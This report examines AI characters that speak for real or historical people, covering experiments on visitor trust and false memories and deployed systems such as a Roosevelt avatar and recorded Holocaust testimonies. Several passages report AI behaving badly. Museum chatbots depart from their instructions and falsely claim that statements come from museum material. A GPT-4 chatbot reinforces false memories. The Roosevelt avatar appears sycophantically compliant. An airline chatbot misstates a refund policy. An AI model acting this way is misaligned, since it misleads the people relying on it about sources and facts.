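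Sturgeon and colleagues also examined the model with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to distinguish true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, the training raised the score of the characters' mistaken beliefs by only 0.05. This suggests that the model learned to talk like Darwin without coming to treat his errors as true. The researchers warn, however, that such a probe may be detecting how plausible a statement sounds rather than what the model believes.

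Open Character Training, a more intensive method, trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and on reflections in the character's voice. It made the characters much firmer, and they stood by their mistaken beliefs 62 percent of the time. They also denied modern facts far more often than the original model did, so a museum that used this method to create a firm Victorian character would get a less reliable guide to science.

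A character could score perfectly on firmness by defending opinions that the real person never expressed. The test used Claude's guesses about what each person would have believed, and about half of these were general misconceptions of the period. Darwin, for example, may have doubted some of them or never thought about them.

The training answers raise the same problem. Asked which smell takes him back somewhere, the model-written Darwin recalls damp vegetation in the forests of Brazil, which he says he first saw at "two-and-twenty". The real Darwin did visit Brazil on the *Beagle*, but he had turned 23 about two weeks before he arrived. The researchers discarded answers that broke character, and this one doesn't. That filter was reasonable for their experiment, but a museum that used it would train its Darwin on invented memories.

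### Five ways to misrepresent a person

These cases suggest five kinds of infidelity. Some can also occur when a system only plays recordings, though usually for a different reason.

| Kind | Example from a generated text | In a retrieval-only system |
|---|---|---|
| Invented event | Renze prepares to sail to New Zealand | Only by implication, if a "yes" to one question plays in answer to another |
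| Misattributed belief | Goebbels claims that he tried to prevent violence against Jews | Only through a false match, as when "No, never" seems to be about fear |
| Anachronism | Van Gogh has memories dated outside his lifetime | Possible when a recorded answer goes out of date |
| Omission | Luisa D.'s mother no longer cuts her finger | Possible if the software never plays the clip, or an editor shortens it |
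| Softened tone | A reunion in Auschwitz becomes a comfort | Unlikely within a whole clip, but possible if the software favours gentler clips |

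## Experiments on what listeners prefer, believe and remember

Auditors find errors like these by checking a text against records, but a museum visitor hears only the conversation. Experiments suggest that visitors often like the least restricted characters best, and that even experts are poor at spotting invented answers.

### A striking worker's favourite food

The Workers' Museum in Copenhagen has a group of mannequins representing strikers of the late 19th century, which most visitors walked straight past. Engstrøm and Løvlie (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material*, used ChatGPT to let people talk to them. They wrote prompts for three workers and gave all three the same historical material from the museum. The characters differed only in their instructions for questions that the material didn't answer:

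- Lars had to say that he knew nothing about that, and ask for a question about his interests.
- Jørgen had to change the subject to something related that the material covered.
- Erik had no instructions for this case.

Ten people tried the characters. Eight were aged 12 to 28 and came from the researchers' networks, and two worked in the museum's education team. They spoke 108 questions to the mannequins, while a researcher typed the questions into ChatGPT and had it read the replies aloud.

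Most of them preferred Erik, whose answers were livelier. Lars couldn't name a favourite food or say whether he had any pets, and he kept repeating the same refusal. Before the test, the two museum employees had stressed the danger of misinformation, but Lars soon frustrated them too, and they much preferred Erik.

Engstrøm and Løvlie found no factual errors in the transcripts, but they found 10 cases in which a character departed from its instructions. In several sessions, a character said that something came from the museum's material when it didn't. That would be a serious failure in a system that speaks for a real person, because a visitor who asked for the source of a remark would be given a false answer.

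The lack of factual errors is also less reassuring because the workers were composites, not real individuals. An answer about Erik's favourite food could hardly be false if a Danish worker of the time might have eaten it. The digital Roosevelt stands for a man who had actual favourite foods, so a made-up answer would be invented testimony.

With ten participants, the pilot is only weak evidence about visitors in general. It shows that people dislike a character who keeps refusing, but not that they would choose an invented answer over a genuine one. Lars had only general history to draw on, with nothing about any particular worker's meals or pets, and no participant met a character who could answer such questions from a real record.

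In a second round, three 14-year-old girls talked to two new characters: Jens, who drew on factual articles, and Mads, who drew on *Pelle the Conqueror*, a novel about the workers' struggle, and answered as its hero. When one girl asked them about their childhoods, Jens described poverty and cramped apartments, while Mads said he had grown up in Sweden with his father after his mother died. She preferred Mads because he seemed more "human". But in general the girls couldn't clearly say how the two differed, apparently because Jens sometimes made up a family life too. The characters departed from their instructions in 5 of 38 answers.

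Løvlie argues in *If These Walls Could Talk* that museums should embrace this and present such characters openly as fiction. His students designed a Viking sorceress who tells visitors' fortunes, so nobody could accuse her of misinforming them. The approach suits Mads, whose memories belong to a character in a novel, but not a survivor, whose account matters because it describes real events.

### Picking out the real Dennett

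Someone who knows a person's work well should be better at noticing invented answers. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes a test of this with a replica of Daniel Dennett. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on 15 of his books and 269 articles. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then asked the model each question four times and kept every answer. Participants saw the five answers to each question and tried to pick Dennett's.

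Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing and the 80 percent that the researchers had predicted. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. Ordinary participants, who had to tell the machine's answers from a human philosopher's, performed near chance.

The experts therefore attributed a machine's words to Dennett about half the time, even though they knew that exactly one of the five answers was real and could compare them all. A museum visitor has neither advantage, because they hear only one answer. A current model would presumably also be harder to detect than GPT-3.

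Knowing Dennett's work misled the experts on one question, which was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven of the 25 chose a model answer saying that some robots already have them. Only five chose Dennett's own answer, in which he denied that current machines have beliefs and recommended the old-fashioned method, "have a baby." Schwitzgebel (2025), one of the researchers, explains why in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*. For most of his career, Dennett was famous for holding that even a chess computer has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is the best way to predict its moves. He became much more sceptical about AI late in life, but those writings are a small part of his work.

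So an answer can closely fit the archive and still not be what the person would say. A widow who tells the builders "that's just how he talked" makes the same kind of judgment as the experts. A retrieval-only system could also have returned Dennett's older view, but a quotation from a 1980s book can carry its date, so the reader can see that he may have changed his mind. The model's answer blended several decades into one undated opinion. Dennett had discussed using the model just to find quotations, though Schwitzgebel thinks most users want more than that.

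The test measured whether people could recognise Dennett's authorship, not whether the answers were accurate. A model's answer that fooled an expert may still have fairly stated what Dennett thought. Private events are harder to judge, because an expert could not learn from reading philosophy whether Dennett once took a particular holiday.

Seeing a face may not help people spot a fake much. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which people tried to pick out the one deepfake, a video that AI had altered, from five videos. About as many succeeded (21.6 percent) as would have by guessing.

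### False memories and false beliefs

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can change what people remember seeing. Two hundred people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. A control group then got no leading questions. The others answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question mentioned the robbers' car, though the robbers had come on foot. Each of them used either a survey form, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on their replies.

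The researchers had told GPT-4 to reinforce the false details. When a participant agreed that there had been a camera where the robbers left their car, the chatbot praised the answer and added that the camera had probably filmed the car and perhaps the robbers' faces. Another participant wasn't sure whether any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that only a few people had noticed the tattoo, and the participant later reported seeing it.

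All participants then answered questions about the video, and almost all answered again a week later. The table gives the share of the five false details they accepted.

| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No leading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the first day, the GPT-4 group accepted more than three times as many false details as the control group, with about twice the confidence. The gap was smaller a week later only because the control group's errors had nearly doubled.

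Little of this transfers directly to a museum. The participants had seen the robbery, so the chatbot distorted their own memories, whereas a museum visitor has no memories of Majdanek to distort. The chatbot also played a police interviewer rather than a witness, and it confirmed false details because the researchers told it to. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of generation either, because the scripted chatbot gave no feedback. A script that praised every wrong answer might have distorted memories just as much.

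The effect of a confident, detailed confirmation probably transfers. Suppose a visitor asks an AI-generated survivor about "the guard with the scar", and the real survivor never mentioned a scar. A model that tends to agree with people may confirm the scar and add where the guard got it, and the visitor will leave believing both. A recorded clip can't add such details, although a "yes" recorded in answer to another question could seem to confirm the scar.

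The results may apply most closely to families. If a daughter asks a generated version of her father about a holiday they took together, invented details in the answer could change her own memory of it.

### Visitors to recorded survivors

Kolb and Kranzlmüller tested a system that answers questions only with recordings of the Holocaust survivor Abba Naor. Of the 46 people who questioned it, only 15 percent were satisfied with the answers and most were neutral, probably because more than a third of the replies didn't fit. But about 70 percent perceived Naor's emotions, 41 percent felt that they were talking to a real human being, and 88 percent wanted such recordings in regular use in museums or schools. More than 90 percent had at least a fair interest in the Holocaust beforehand, so a less interested school class might be harder to please.

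When Kolb and Kranzlmüller asked people to rank four features, about 70 percent put a large pool of answers first, far ahead of picture quality, ease of use and the 3D display. This fits the Copenhagen pilot, where people also wanted their questions answered. While a witness is alive, filming more answers can satisfy much of that wish.

*Effects of Visual Modality on Conversations with Interactive Digital Testimonies* (Kolb, Maiolo and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which visitors put 1,667 questions to Pinchas Gutter's recording over three days. Two annotators working for the project judged that only 3.3 percent of the questions had no suitable recorded answer. This supports the reported coverage of 95 percent much better than the forecast that Traum and colleagues cited.

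The review also describes a comparison between Gutter's recording, which 25 people questioned, and a living survivor, whom 28 people met. A larger share of the recording group could connect with the story. This counts somewhat against the idea that playback leaves people unmoved, but it doesn't show that playback is better than a meeting, because the groups were small and the report included no significance test and left out much of the method.

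Kolb and colleagues' experiments used only recorded answers. In one, 82 people heard a survivor either with or without video. In the other, 51 people compared ordinary video with 3D. Video seemed more authentic than sound alone, and 3D seemed more authentic still, although the glasses were uncomfortable. The survivors' words came from the same recordings in every version. A visitor's sense of authenticity is therefore a poor measure of fidelity, because it can change while fidelity stays the same.

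Trust can also depend only loosely on who or what produced the words. *AI Definitions in Flux* (Aavaranta, Almevik and colleagues, 2026) draws on observations and group interviews involving 406 people, most of them school students, who questioned recorded survivors in Sweden. Many called the survivors "honest" and "real", and mentioned their smiles, pauses and eye contact. Yet some took Tobias Rawet, a real survivor, for an AI-generated character with fictional memories, or for a blend of several people's testimony. Most participants trusted the stories whatever they assumed about the AI, and several said they would have been more sceptical if a commercial platform had presented the same content.

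A generated survivor could have the same smiles and appear in the same museum, and visitors would probably trust it too, at least until someone told them it was generated. Løvlie's team saw something similar when art museum visitors browsed a collection labelled by software, which called a picture of open-heart surgery a "guitar". Many visitors didn't notice such errors, and others doubted their own interpretation.

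### What a label changes

An obvious remedy is to tell visitors which words a machine wrote, and such labels do seem to lower people's opinion of what they read. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust even among people who already suspected its use. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when they were labelled "AI-generated".

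Readers can also value first-person stories less when they learn that AI generated them. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), researchers told people this about stories they had just read. One reader replied, "I no longer value what I read." Others felt uneasy but still found the stories useful.

Thinking less of a message doesn't necessarily stop people from believing it. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Most participants relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even after an explicit warning that it was fake, including some who said they believed the warning. The framing of the task may partly explain this, since people who have just watched a confession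 may assume they are supposed to use it.

Results for text are similar. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues put different authorship labels on messages about policies such as geoengineering and drug imports. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, the AI label didn't stop people from believing the messages. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that fact-checks made viewers less likely to think fake videos were real but didn't repair the politicians' reputations, though the bad feelings had largely faded by the end of the week.

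Museum visitors who learn that a survivor's answer is generated may value the exhibit less and still believe that the guard had a scar. However, none of these experiments involved a survivor, and people may take a warning more seriously in a museum than in an online study.

Labels can also make people doubt genuine recordings. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which readers distrust AI-written text when they believe that some of the content is AI-generated and some isn't. An exhibit that mixed clips with generated speech would create that situation. Even though the Swedish Holocaust Museum used no generated speech, visitors who saw its recordings at the Gothenburg Book Fair in 2023 asked whether the footage was synthetic. Staff blamed the description "AI-powered", and the museum stopped using "AI" in its publicity. Its educators now explain that the testimonies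 are filmed and that AI matches questions to answers, which is more informative than a label saying only that AI was involved.

Later generations may also distrust AI less. *Can AI make Hitler cry?* (2025) compared four generations' views of AI-generated Holocaust content. The first two were sceptical, while the third and fourth trusted AI tools more. If that pattern holds, the people furthest from the events will be the least suspicious of an invented answer.

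### What preferences can settle

Preference studies can show builders which questions to record, how many refusals visitors will tolerate and whether a fallback reply annoys them. But they can't establish whether a survivor said something or would have accepted it as her own, because every visitor might prefer a version of her story that she would have rejected.

Preferences may also depend on what people think they are hearing. The reader who stopped valuing the stories had no objection to the words until the researchers revealed their source. A museum that plans to label its generated answers should therefore test them with the labels on, because ratings from people who don't know the source could badly overstate how much visitors will like the finished exhibit.

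A search found no experiment that compared recorded and generated answers from the same witness. *Mirroring the Past* (2026) studied history learning with 36 participants, but all its narrators were AI-generated. Researchers could make the comparison with a living survivor by filming her answers, having a model generate replies to the same questions from the rest of her testimony, and randomly assigning visitors to clips, unlabelled replies or labelled replies. A week later, they would ask the visitors what she had said and check their answers against the film. If visitors who heard labelled replies held no more false beliefs than those who saw clips, that would greatly weaken one major objection to generation.

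## Systems in use in museums, families, courts and expert services

Museums and families have used systems that speak for real people without waiting for such an experiment. This table lists current and past systems, whose words come from recordings, language models and, in one case, a relative's script.

| System | Source of the words | Consent | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to TR, a digital Theodore Roosevelt | A model composes them from his papers, biographies and prepared stories | None; he died in 1919 | A notice on site states that AI generates the persona |
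| Survivor Stories, with ten Holocaust survivors | Clips that the survivors recorded | Yes, to recorded answers | The museum rules out generative AI, but the web page advertises "AI-powered video chat" |
| Big Sonia, with the survivor Sonia Warshawski | Clips that she recorded in 2021 | Yes, to recorded answers | The museum states that every answer comes from her |
| Fredbot, the Kurzweil family's chatbot | Apparently, sentences from Fred Kurzweil's papers | None; he died decades earlier | The family built it themselves |
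| SchoolAI's Anne Frank | Free generation | None | A disclaimer warns that the recreation may be imperfect |
| The Christopher Pelkey video | His sister's script | None from him | The figure explains at the start that AI recreated him |

Experience with these systems can show whether people use them and whether the software keeps running. Checking whether the answers are faithful takes more work, because someone has to compare them with the sources.

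### A Roosevelt for any question

Talk to TR, at the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library in North Dakota, has the fullest public documentation of any constrained system. A visitor holds down a button, asks a question and lets go, and a life-size Roosevelt on an LED wall begins to answer. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, report that it engaged nearly 5,000 visitors in its first two weeks, in July 2026. In one logged period, visitors pressed the button 653 times and got 457 complete answers, which began after 2.8 seconds on average. Most of the other attempts ended because the visitor pressed the button again.

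Those figures are good for a machine that runs all day without an operator, but an invented answer can come as quickly as an accurate one.

A language model transcribes each scanned page in the exhibit's archive of about 300,000 records. The transcription goes straight into a search index, where archivists can correct or withdraw it later. Waiting for archivists to review every record first would leave most of the collection unsearchable for years. But GPT-4.1, the model the team chose, got about one word in ten wrong in a test on handwritten and typed pages, and handwriting caused the most trouble. A passage from an unreviewed letter may therefore contain words that Roosevelt never wrote.

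Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this affects the exhibit. They describe the avatar's knowledge base in one place as a subset that curators have reviewed, but write elsewhere that unreviewed records can also be retrieved.

#### What Roosevelt thinks of social media

The exhibit's most unusual feature is its method for answering questions about the modern world, which Wang and colleagues call Cross-Era Analogical Grounding. Their example is a visitor who asks, "What do you think about social media?"

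1. A mid-sized language model, the "picker", looks for a theme from Roosevelt's time that resembles the question. It chooses reaching the people directly, over the heads of the gatekeepers.
2. The picker selects one of 108 stories that curators have prepared. This one is "Words Sharper Than Swords", about how Roosevelt moved the public with his voice and pen.
3. It writes a search query about Roosevelt, the press and the "bully pulpit", along with a short note on why the story is relevant.
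4. The software searches the archive. It finds excerpts from a book called *The Bully Pulpit*, probably Doris Kearns Goodwin's 2013 history, and some of Roosevelt's own writing about using the presidency to reach citizens.
5. The main model receives all this, plus a description of Roosevelt's character and manner, and composes the reply.

Wang and colleagues write the last step as *r* = LLM(*q*, *s*, *E*, *ρ*, persona), where *r* is the reply, *q* the question, *s* the story, *E* the evidence from the archive and *ρ* the picker's note. The formula includes no later check of *r* against *E*.

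Such a step might have helped even in this example. Roosevelt replies that in his day "the newspapers were my bully pulpit", but in the evidence that phrase refers to the presidency. The slip is small, and many visitors would not be bothered by it. Wang and colleagues also say that the answer contains no reference to anything after 1919, although it begins "Social media, you call it?"

A bigger problem is that the opinion depends largely on which parallel is chosen. The reply ends with the claim that a citizen with a just cause and the means "can rouse the whole country", which sounds like approval of social media. But in 1906 Roosevelt gave a speech comparing some journalists to a man with a muck-rake, who looks only at the filth on the floor. If the picker had chosen that speech, the reply might have disapproved of social media and been just as well documented. The archive limits which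 facts the model can use, but it doesn't establish what Roosevelt would have concluded from them.

A human interpreter in costume would face the same choice, but visitors could ask him afterwards, when he was out of character, how he had arrived at the answer.

#### Answers from the opening days

Some questions don't need a parallel, because Roosevelt wrote about the subject himself. North Dakota News Cooperative's *Roosevelt AI avatar ready for your questions* reports that the avatar named Washington, Jefferson and Lincoln as the top three presidents. But in *The Naval War of 1812*, which he published at 23, the real Roosevelt called Jefferson "perhaps the most incapable Executive that ever filled the presidential chair", and his view doesn't seem to have softened much with age.

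The three presidents on the avatar's list are the ones beside Roosevelt on Mount Rushmore, so a language model could easily produce that list without consulting anything he wrote. The exhibit's design allows this because, to save time, the main model decides whether a question requires a search, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may skip one it needs. Nobody has published the log for this answer, so the cause could also be a poor search or a model that failed to use the results.

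President Trump visited on July 1 and asked the Roosevelt avatar about the Panama Canal, which Roosevelt's administration had begun. *President Trump Chats With AI Teddy Roosevelt About the Panama Canal* (Novak, 2026) reports that Trump later told a crowd he had also asked how Roosevelt felt about Democrats giving the canal away for $1. Jimmy Carter signed a treaty in 1977 to hand over the canal, but the $1 price is a myth. In an incomplete video that seems to show the reply, the avatar says it meant the canal to serve the American people, "not slip away through inaction or endless talk."

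The avatar may have corrected the price in the missing part, but in the part on video it appears to take Trump's side on a treaty that Carter signed 58 years after Roosevelt died. This is awkward because the avatar declines to discuss living presidents and told the North Dakota reporter, "I'll leave today's politics to the living." In Grabien's *Trump Interacts with AI President Theodore Roosevelt at the Theodore Roosevelt Library*, a transcript of another exchange, the avatar speaks of the storms that presidents face and tells Trump, "I know you know that feeling yourself." Like Kara Swisher's digital twin, the avatar seems too compliant.

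#### Who checks him

The exhibit has three filters. The first scans the visitor's words for threats and attempts to manipulate the model, and the second uses a small model to classify the same words. The third reviews the AI Roosevelt's lines as it speaks them. By default the third filter only observes the lines, but staff can set it to revise or block them.

The team decided that a safety check must never make the avatar stall or fall silent, after an early filter found the word "kill" in innocent phrases such as "killer view" and ended the session. This rule is almost the reverse of Pearl's. The filters also have a different purpose, which Wang and colleagues describe as guarding against manipulation and improper content, not against claims that the archive doesn't support.

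Historians check some answers for accuracy. Michael Bakalars, a technical director at Microsoft, told the North Dakota reporter that about 50 historians had access to the responses and that the team consulted them whenever someone asked a question. If so, the historians must have found mistakes, but no one has published how many.

Wang and colleagues write that running the exhibit can't show whether its answers are faithful to the record or how often its Roosevelt lapses into anachronism. They say someone would have to compare the replies systematically with their sources. The exhibit keeps the transcripts and retrieval records needed for this comparison for up to 30 days.

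Visitors get mixed messages about what they are hearing. LemonSlice (2026), the company that animates Roosevelt's face, promised answers "in his own words". By contrast, Wang and colleagues write that even a well-sourced answer "remains a novel utterance that the historical figure never spoke". On its page *How we use artificial intelligence*, the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library calls its AI agent a point of access and "not an authority". The notice at the exhibit is also accurate, but it can't show visitors which parts of an answer Roosevelt would have recognised.

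The library also offers Campfire, a free online tool that searches the same collection and answers in text with citations to the documents. It doesn't speak as Roosevelt. In its guide to the paper by Wang and colleagues, the library tells other institutions that they can stop at a search tool like this, and names "putting words in a real person's mouth" as a serious risk. A researcher would lose little by using Campfire, but a ten-year-old on a family trip probably wouldn't use it.

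### Ten survivors and thirty seconds

Survivor Stories opened at the Museum of Jewish Heritage in New York in January 2025. The system matches each question to a recorded answer and plays it unedited. Mann Publications' launch announcement, *Museum of Jewish Heritage Launches New AI Installation and Web Resource*, says the technology will not "interpret, imagine, manipulate or generate new or composite responses."

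The exhibit lets visitors put a question to a group of ten survivors, whereas in Dimensions in Testimony they question one at a time. The software picks the survivor with the best answer, and the visitor can then ask to hear from the next one. The museum worried that someone who heard only from a camp prisoner would assume that every survivor had been in a camp. Among the ten, Toby Levy hid in a barn and Jerry Lindenstraus escaped to Shanghai. Each story comes with its own face and voice, which preserves differences that a single survivor composed from all ten accounts would blur.

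The format covers each survivor in less depth. Each was filmed for only half a day, according to Bass Lab, whereas Pinchas Gutter was filmed for a week. Levy has 114 clips. If the others recorded about as many, all ten survivors together have fewer clips than Gutter alone.

The clips are also very short. Berger watched some of the filming and reports in the New York Times article *Long After Surviving the Nazis, They Use A.I. to Remind the World* that the crew asked the survivors to keep each answer to 30 seconds or less. The survivors were used to telling their stories at length in schools, and the request briefly distressed some of them. When a volunteer asked Levy about her hiding places, she began to describe the barn she had shared with eight relatives, and the Polish woman and her 16-year-old son who had risked their lives to feed them. The volunteer asked whether they could "do it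 very brief". On the second take Levy said, "The first hiding place was a cellar. The second place was a barn."

So the clip is unedited, as the museum promises, but Levy had edited the story herself at the volunteer's request. The woman and her son are missing from that answer, much as the blood is missing from ChatGPT's summary of Luisa D.'s testimony. The two omissions still differ in an important way. Levy knew what she was leaving out, said the shorter version in her own words, and could tell the rest in reply to another question. (Berger doesn't say whether she did.)

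Short answers are also easily matched to the wrong question. "The second place was a barn" could seem to answer a question about where Levy slept after the war. But some short answers are hard to improve. Levy replied "My revenge is I'm here" when the interviewer asked what revenge she had sought.

In its teacher's guide, *Survivor Stories* (2025), the Museum of Jewish Heritage explains that the survivors answered more than 120 of students' most common questions, that not every question has an answer, and that the system's matching "is not perfect". It suggests rewording a question or trying another survivor. It also reminds teachers that survivors can get dates, places and names wrong, especially 80 years later. Reproducing their answers verbatim preserves those errors.

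According to the guide, teachers should not hand students a list of questions, because part of the point is for students to follow their own curiosity. The Danish museum with the Carl Nielsen chatbot, by contrast, had to print cards with questions that would work. This suggests that a fixed set of clips can support a fairly free conversation, though it doesn't show that the New York system answers better, since the guide includes no error rate.

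Students who go straight to USC's *Survivor Stories*, the page where people ask their questions, aren't told there that the answers are recordings. The page invites them to "engage in meaningful dialogue" with the survivors through "AI-powered video chat". Some visitors in Sweden took a recorded survivor for an AI-generated character, and this wording could easily lead to the same mistake. USC could fix this by adding one sentence to explain that the answers are recorded.

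### Big Sonia

The Museum of Kansas City has an exhibit closely related to the Sonia Warshawski hologram that Pearl's charity helped develop for classrooms. It opened in September 2025 and shows Warshawski on a roughly life-size monitor, in the leopard-print chair she sat in for the filming. She recorded the answers in 2021, and her granddaughter Leah, a filmmaker, worked on the exhibit with StoryFile.

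The two descriptions of how Warshawski's recordings work don't quite match. Pearl says the hologram stops if Warshawski never said something. According to the Museum of Kansas City's *Big Sonia*, the exhibit "delivers the closest matching pre-recorded response", which the museum says ensures that every interaction reflects her authentic testimony. But every question has a closest match, even one she never answered, so the software needs a confidence threshold, like the one in Gutter's system, below which it plays no answer. It may well have one, and the classroom version may use different settings. A museum that wants to promise authenticity should say whether its exhibit has such a threshold.

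Visitors can avoid much of the risk by choosing from suggested questions, which the exhibit groups by topic. In KSHB's *New exhibit lets you ask Sonia Warshawski questions using tech*, a reporter chose one that asked why people need to know about the Holocaust. Warshawski answered that it was important "to speak for those who didn't make it", and recalled dying prisoners telling the others that if they survived, they should tell the world. The answer fits the question, but a suggested question tests the recording more than the system's ability to find the right answer. The museum and the television station give different sizes for the archive, one saying over 400 questions and the other over 300.

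"No generative AI" can also mean different things. StoryFile's chief executive, Stephen Smith, who had earlier interviewed Gutter, told The Art Newspaper (2023) that the company used generative AI "right through the whole system" of another exhibit, Voices From the Front, except in the story itself. Visitors there also heard only recorded answers, so museums would do better to say who spoke the words than which kind of AI an exhibit uses.

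### A father's papers and a girl's diary

Fredbot, the chatbot of Ray Kurzweil's father, Fred, is the main example of a family-made retrieval system, though accounts differ on whether it only retrieved. Lee describes it as returning sentences Fred wrote. Stanford Magazine calls it a chatbot "that will write in the voice of his father", which sounds more like generation. Ray told NPR (2023) that it would "answer something similar to what I remember he would have said", which could describe either.

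Lee's account is probably right, because it is the most specific and because the project dates from 2016, when software could search a collection of sentences quite well but couldn't write convincingly as a particular man. The magazine's phrase may just be a loose summary.

Even if every sentence was Fred's, he hadn't written any of them for this purpose, whereas Gutter and Levy knew that strangers would hear their answers. The family digitised thousands of documents, including lecture notes and love letters. Fred died when Ray was 22, long before anyone could have asked him whether his love letters could be used to answer his granddaughter's questions. Retrieval rules out invented testimony, but it can still reveal something private or give a person's words a new meaning.

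Amy Kurzweil, who gathered many of the papers and wrote a graphic memoir about the project, worried about accuracy too. In *Simulation = Memory + Emotion*, a conversation with her father, she pointed out that Fred was "not around to fact check" her book or an algorithm that might take liberties with his language. A family can do some of that checking because they have the letters and can look up any sentence. Ray thought the dialogues sounded like his father.

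SchoolAI's Anne Frank chatbot had no such connection to a text. Before asking it about Auschwitz, Lee accepted a disclaimer that said "I may not provide a perfect recreation", as quoted in *Uncanny Testimony*, an excerpt from Bunk's essay. The disclaimer understates the problem, because Frank left no account of Auschwitz to recreate.

The chatbot's reply about Frank being alone and missing her family is also misleading. The guards did separate Frank from her father, but her mother and sister were in the camp with her. The reply ended by asking what had made Lee interested in "this part of my story". A student would have to know the history already to notice anything wrong, and the friendly question encourages them to carry on.

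Anne Frank's wishes are unusually clear for someone who died so young. In 1944 she was rewriting her diary because she hoped to publish it. A chatbot limited to quoting the diary would at least give readers words she had prepared for them, and it could not describe Auschwitz.

Ginsburg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?* that Germany's Social Democratic Party has produced an AI version of a woman whom the Nazis persecuted, and that other institutions are planning AI avatars of witnesses. Ginsburg calls this a sacrilege.

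### A dead man addresses his killer

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. At the sentencing in 2025, after ten people had spoken in support of Pelkey, his family played a video in which an AI likeness of him spoke words written by his sister, Stacey Wales. The likeness introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI", according to NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot*. It told Horcasitas that the two of them could probably have been friends in another life, and that it believed in forgiveness "and in God who forgives".

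The video followed a fixed script, so no language model could hallucinate and no one could ask it a question. But the words were invented testimony, even if they matched what Pelkey believed. His family had known him for decades and understood his views better than any model could, but they could only say what they thought he would have said.

The judge, Todd Lang, seems to have treated the words as Pelkey's. "I love that AI," he said, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. He felt that it was genuine, and that "his obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas" reflected the character he had heard about that day. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had sought. CBS News reported that Pelkey's family had asked for the maximum sentence, even though they offered forgiveness in his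 name.

A message of forgiveness makes the victim more sympathetic, even though it might seem to help the defendant. The figure also told the court that the video was "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, "not how the courtroom portrayed" him. In effect, an invented witness vouched for its own accuracy, and the defence could not cross-examine it.

Horcasitas appealed. The state and Pelkey's family replied that the video was clearly credited to his sister and no different from other videos that families play at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). Their argument is reasonable, since relatives often show photographs and home movies set to music, and nobody requires a tribute to be balanced.

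On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new hearing (Bontke, 2026, *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*). The panel found that the judge had relied on an unreliable video. *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the panel as noting that no Arizona case had dealt with an AI depiction of a victim offered as victim impact evidence.

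The disclosure in this case was about as good as it could be. The figure explained what it was in its first sentences, and Judge Lang knew that the family had made it. He still spoke of "his" forgiveness. People in the deepfake experiment also relied on a confession after being warned that it was fake, but they were members of the public in an online study, whereas Lang weighs evidence for a living. This is only one case, and he may have been speaking loosely to comfort a grieving family, though the appeals court evidently didn't read it that way.

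Wales could have avoided all of these problems by playing the real footage of Pelkey already in the video and then telling Horcasitas, in her own voice, that she believed her brother would have forgiven him. The court could have given her opinion whatever weight it deserved. This would probably have been less moving, which is one reason to prefer it in a courtroom.

The opinion is published, so Arizona's trial judges now have a precedent to follow. A broader rule may come from the federal courts, whose rules committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The rule would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. It would have done little about the Pelkey video, because federal rules don't bind state courts and most evidence rules don't apply at sentencing. The proposal is also aimed at conclusions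 a machine reaches, such as a software estimate of a car's speed, whereas the conclusion about Pelkey's forgiveness came from his sister.

### Experts under licence

A living expert can read an answer and object to it. Companies such as Delphi let coaches, authors and other experts offer chatbots built on their own material, and some experts charge for access. It can be hard to say whether an expert has approved the answers, because the expert can approve the sources, a sample of the answers, or each answer before a client sees it.

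Most of the appeal of an AI twin is that the expert doesn't have to review every reply, since an expert who reads each one might as well write it. Swisher approved her twin's recorded responses by speaking them herself. For answers composed by a model, she could only try the twin, as any user might, and complain about what she heard.

Liability for invented advice is less settled, but a small Canadian case offers some guidance. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and made the airline pay, ruling that a company is responsible for what is on its website, whether a page or a chatbot provides it.

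An expert who puts a duplicate of herself on her own site is in much the same position as the airline, although the decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere and concerned an airline rather than a doctor. If a separate company runs the duplicate, its contract with the expert can settle which of them bears the cost, but it doesn't by itself settle what either owes a client who took bad advice.

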